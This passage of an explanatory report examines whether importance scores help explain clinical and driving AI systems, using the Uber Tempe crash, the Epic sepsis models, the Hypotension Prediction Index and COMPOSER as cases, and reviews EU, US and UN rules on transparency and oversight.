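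Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes. The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. This version recognized the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, forecast that she would cross the car's path, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before that time. The September version also contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

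### The Epic sepsis models

Hospitals can find out that a model works badly without knowing how it reaches its predictions. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, which means the model had a 63 percent chance of giving a higher risk to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, at the usual alert settings, the model caught 33 percent of cases and only 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

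Epic had reported much better results. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis and its starting time. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Explaining the model's predictions would not have settled this disagreement, which was about what the model should predict.

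The first model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a high risk estimate may come too late to give the doctor new information. A hospital could have noticed this problem from a high importance score for an antibiotic order, but it could also have noticed it from a list of the model's inputs.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that leaves out this input and that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of the patients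 the new version flagged developed sepsis, about twice the share for the old version. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

The same risk score can mean different things in different health systems. One system needed a threshold of 14 out of 100 to catch 60 percent of cases, and another needed 37. The results exclude between 10 and 30 percent of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within their first hour, before the result of a standard blood test was available.

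Results for whole visits don't show how often a single warning is wrong. The model updates its estimate every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues counted each estimate separately and found that sepsis began within four hours after only 2 to 4 percent of those above the threshold. If a hospital added importance scores, they would mostly explain warnings that were not followed by sepsis within four hours. The scores might help a nurse dismiss such a warning faster, but this would need testing.

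### What clinicians say about live alerts

Surveys suggest that clinicians learn little from many of the sepsis alerts they receive. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System* (Ginestra, Giannini and Schweickert, 2019) examines an alert system at a Philadelphia teaching hospital. The system raised 362 alerts for patients outside intensive care over six weeks in late 2016. The researchers asked each patient's nurse and provider (a doctor or other prescriber) to answer questions within six hours.

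| Answer | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Found something new about the patient after the alert | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the patient's risk | 55% | 62% |
| Changed the patient's care because of the alert | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Nurses answered Ginestra and colleagues' survey for half of the alerts and providers for 30 percent, so people with strong opinions may have had too much influence on the results. An earlier conference report on the same survey, *clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, covers 247 of the alerts. In it, clinicians who found an alert unhelpful complained that irrelevant findings or abnormalities they already knew about had triggered it. Those who found an alert helpful mentioned better communication within the team and closer monitoring of the patient.

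A more recent survey, *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026), found similar complaints. Of 80 doctors in training, 42 considered both their hospital's sepsis alert and the treatment advice that came with it unhelpful. Among the 67 who were dissatisfied with at least one of them, 75 percent said the tools often flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 69 percent said septic patients already had the right orders in place.

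Importance scores could help with the first complaint if they showed at a glance that an alert came from a known, harmless abnormality. They can't help with the second, because an alert about a patient already receiving treatment is redundant even with a perfect explanation. Hospitals would do better to suppress such alerts.

### An index that follows blood pressure

The Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product for surgery and intensive care, is meant to warn clinicians before a patient's blood pressure falls too low. It scores the likelihood, from 0 to 100, that mean arterial pressure will fall below 65 millimeters of mercury for at least a minute. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*, it uses 23 features of the arterial pressure waveform, the curve of pressure during each heartbeat. This suggests that the index detects early signs that a clinician would miss.

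*AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* (Michard, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that the index mostly follows current blood pressure. In 100 surgical patients, the index and the mean pressure at the same moment had an absolute rank correlation of 0.99. The index reaches 85, the recommended alert level, at a pressure of about 71 to 73 mmHg. Across all possible alert levels, the index and the pressure itself predicted low pressure equally well. Michard and colleagues attribute this to how the developers selected the training data, from which the model mainly learned that low current pressure predicts low future pressure.

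*The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compares alerts directly and shows how a product can still seem better than a simple rule. It analyzes recordings from 91 operations with 448 episodes of low blood pressure. The clinicians did not see the index during these operations, so it could not have influenced their treatment.

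| Alert | Alerts followed by low pressure | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 56% | 2.6 minutes |
| Index at 85 or more | 31% | 2.4 minutes |
| Pressure below 72 | 27% | 2.2 minutes |
| Pressure below 75 | 20% | 3.5 minutes |

The index's large advantage over a pressure alarm in the first row seems to come from a waiting rule, not from the analysis of the waveform. The alert in that row appears only after the index has stayed high for 40 seconds, while the pressure alarms go off at once. Without the delay, the index performs about as well as an alarm at a pressure of 72. When Rellum and colleagues gave the pressure alarms the same delay, the differences largely disappeared.

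Segment scores would probably not have revealed this. If a method gave the last 20 seconds of the waveform a high score, the model might have detected a subtle change in the shape of the pulse, or it might have used the segment's average pressure. To tell these apart, a researcher could replace the segment with one that has the same average pressure but a different pulse shape. If the index hardly changed, the shape would matter little. This test requires running altered waveforms through the product, which a hospital may not be able to do.

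Scores for the 23 features would be hard to interpret as well. Many features of a pressure waveform rise and fall with the average, so the importance could be spread over several of them, and the model might seem to use complex information. The comparison with a pressure alarm avoids this problem because it needs only recordings of the index and the pressure. It also shows whether the complex model predicts any better than a simple one, which importance scores can't show.

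The index can be useful even though it follows current pressure. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* combined 11 randomized trials with 789 patients and found that care guided by the index shortened the time at low pressure by 16 minutes on average. Those trials compared the index with standard care, so an alarm at a pressure of 72 might have shortened it just as much. So far, less time at low pressure has not led to better recovery. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial with 150 lung-surgery patients in which 6.7 percent of the group with the index and 4.2 percent of the other group had kidney injury, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Michard and colleagues report that a trial with more than 900 patients found no reduction in kidney injury, other complications or deaths.

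### An alert that comes with reasons

A sepsis alert that shows which inputs contributed most to the prediction has been linked to fewer deaths. The University of California San Diego introduced the system, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments in December 2022. COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. The alert appears when a nurse opens the record of a high-risk patient. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is under way, or that she will notify a doctor immediately.

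*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the alert was introduced with 1,152 from the five months after. In the later period, 9.5 percent died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends, the season and how ill the patients were predicted 11.4 percent without the alert, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5). In the same period, 53.4 percent of patients received the full recommended treatment, compared with a predicted 48.4 percent.

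The design does not rule out other explanations. The hospitals did not assign patients to the alert at random. The actual death rate before they introduced the alert was 10.3 percent, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have increased. Only one of the two departments had a significant fall in deaths. The staff also received training and regular feedback, which may have made them more alert to sepsis regardless of what the software displayed.

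Even if the alert saved lives, the study can't show whether the reasons helped. Every nurse who saw an alert also saw the reasons, so no group received the alert alone. The study also doesn't report whether nurses read the reasons. Nurses promised to notify a doctor after more than half of the alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. But nurses probably made this promise for the patients who looked most ill, whom doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

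Other features of COMPOSER may matter more than the displayed reasons. The network makes no prediction when a patient's data differ too much from its training data, which reduces false alarms. The alerts were also rare, at about 1.65 per nurse per month. To detect a decline in the model's performance, the hospital tracks the typical values of the inputs and, every two weeks, the share of correct alerts. It doesn't rely on changes in importance scores, which the proposal for Britain's National Health Service recommends tracking.

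The hospital's later work also aims to make alerts more accurate. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) adds a language model to assess patients whose risk scores are uncertain. The model covers 19 conditions, most of which can be mistaken for sepsis, such as a blood clot in the lungs. A doctor can check another diagnosis against the patient's symptoms more easily than a list of influential inputs.

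Evidence from other sepsis systems has similar limits. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an alert called TREWS in five hospitals. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, but clinicians may respond faster to some kinds of patients than others. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews eight studies of real-time sepsis models. Three of the models had a clear method for explaining predictions, and most of the evidence came from past records.

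### European law

As of December 2026, none of the main European, US or UN rules on hospital alarms and automated driving requires importance scores. These rules mostly require documentation, test results and records, and leave the method of explanation to the manufacturer.

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Medical software is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it, which is usual for software that monitors vital signs. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". A deployer is an organization that uses the system, such as a hospital. The instructions must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable", so a system without such features can still comply.

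Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and to disregard or override it. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much. A manufacturer can't assume that displaying importance scores meets this last requirement, since explanations increased over-reliance in some experiments with clinicians.

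The Act comes closest to addressing importance scores in Annex IV, which lists the technical documentation a manufacturer must prepare. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, its main design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters". The manufacturer must describe this relevance for the system as a whole, not for each prediction, and can choose how to determine it. The documentation should also include rules like the one that discarded the Tempe pedestrian's earlier positions.

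Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, such as the triage of emergency patients, so it excludes a bedside alarm that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the original text, they were to start on August 2, 2026 for most uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

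European data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. In a case about credit checks, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that giving someone a complex formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Such an explanation is closer to a counterfactual than to an importance score. An alarm that a nurse assesses before anyone acts on it would usually fall outside this right.

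### US rules on medical software

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyze signals such as an arterial waveform. The Hypotension Prediction Index analyzes this waveform, so it can't qualify even if the manufacturer adds a good explanation of its predictions.

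The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support software. It suggests that developers describe the algorithm's logic, the data behind it and its validation results in plain language, so that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data. Importance scores could supplement this information, but the guidance doesn't recommend them. In the 2022 version, the FDA listed sepsis alarm software among the products it regulates. It revised the guidance in January 2026 to relax the policy for some software that offers a single recommendation.

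For AI systems that do count as devices, draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report how well it performs for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor it. In 2024, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators published principles that call for information about a model's logic "when available". Neither document is binding.

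### Rules on automated driving

The AI Act's requirements on transparency and human oversight do not apply directly to cars, but the EU has to take them into account when it writes its technical rules for vehicles. Those rules also draw on UN regulations.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane on roads closed to pedestrians. It requires a recorder that logs events such as switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency maneuver. If the car in the Tempe crash had recorded only these events, investigators would have learned that the system was active, but not that it kept changing how it classified the woman.

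In January 2026, a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation on automated driving. It requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Importance scores could be part of that evidence, but the draft doesn't require them. In the United States, federal regulators require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The reports describe the vehicle and the circumstances but not the software's forecasts.

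Investigators can calculate importance scores after a crash if the manufacturer has kept the sensor data, the software, and the classes and forecasts. If it has kept only the scores that the car computed while driving, investigators can't recover the data or test another explanation.
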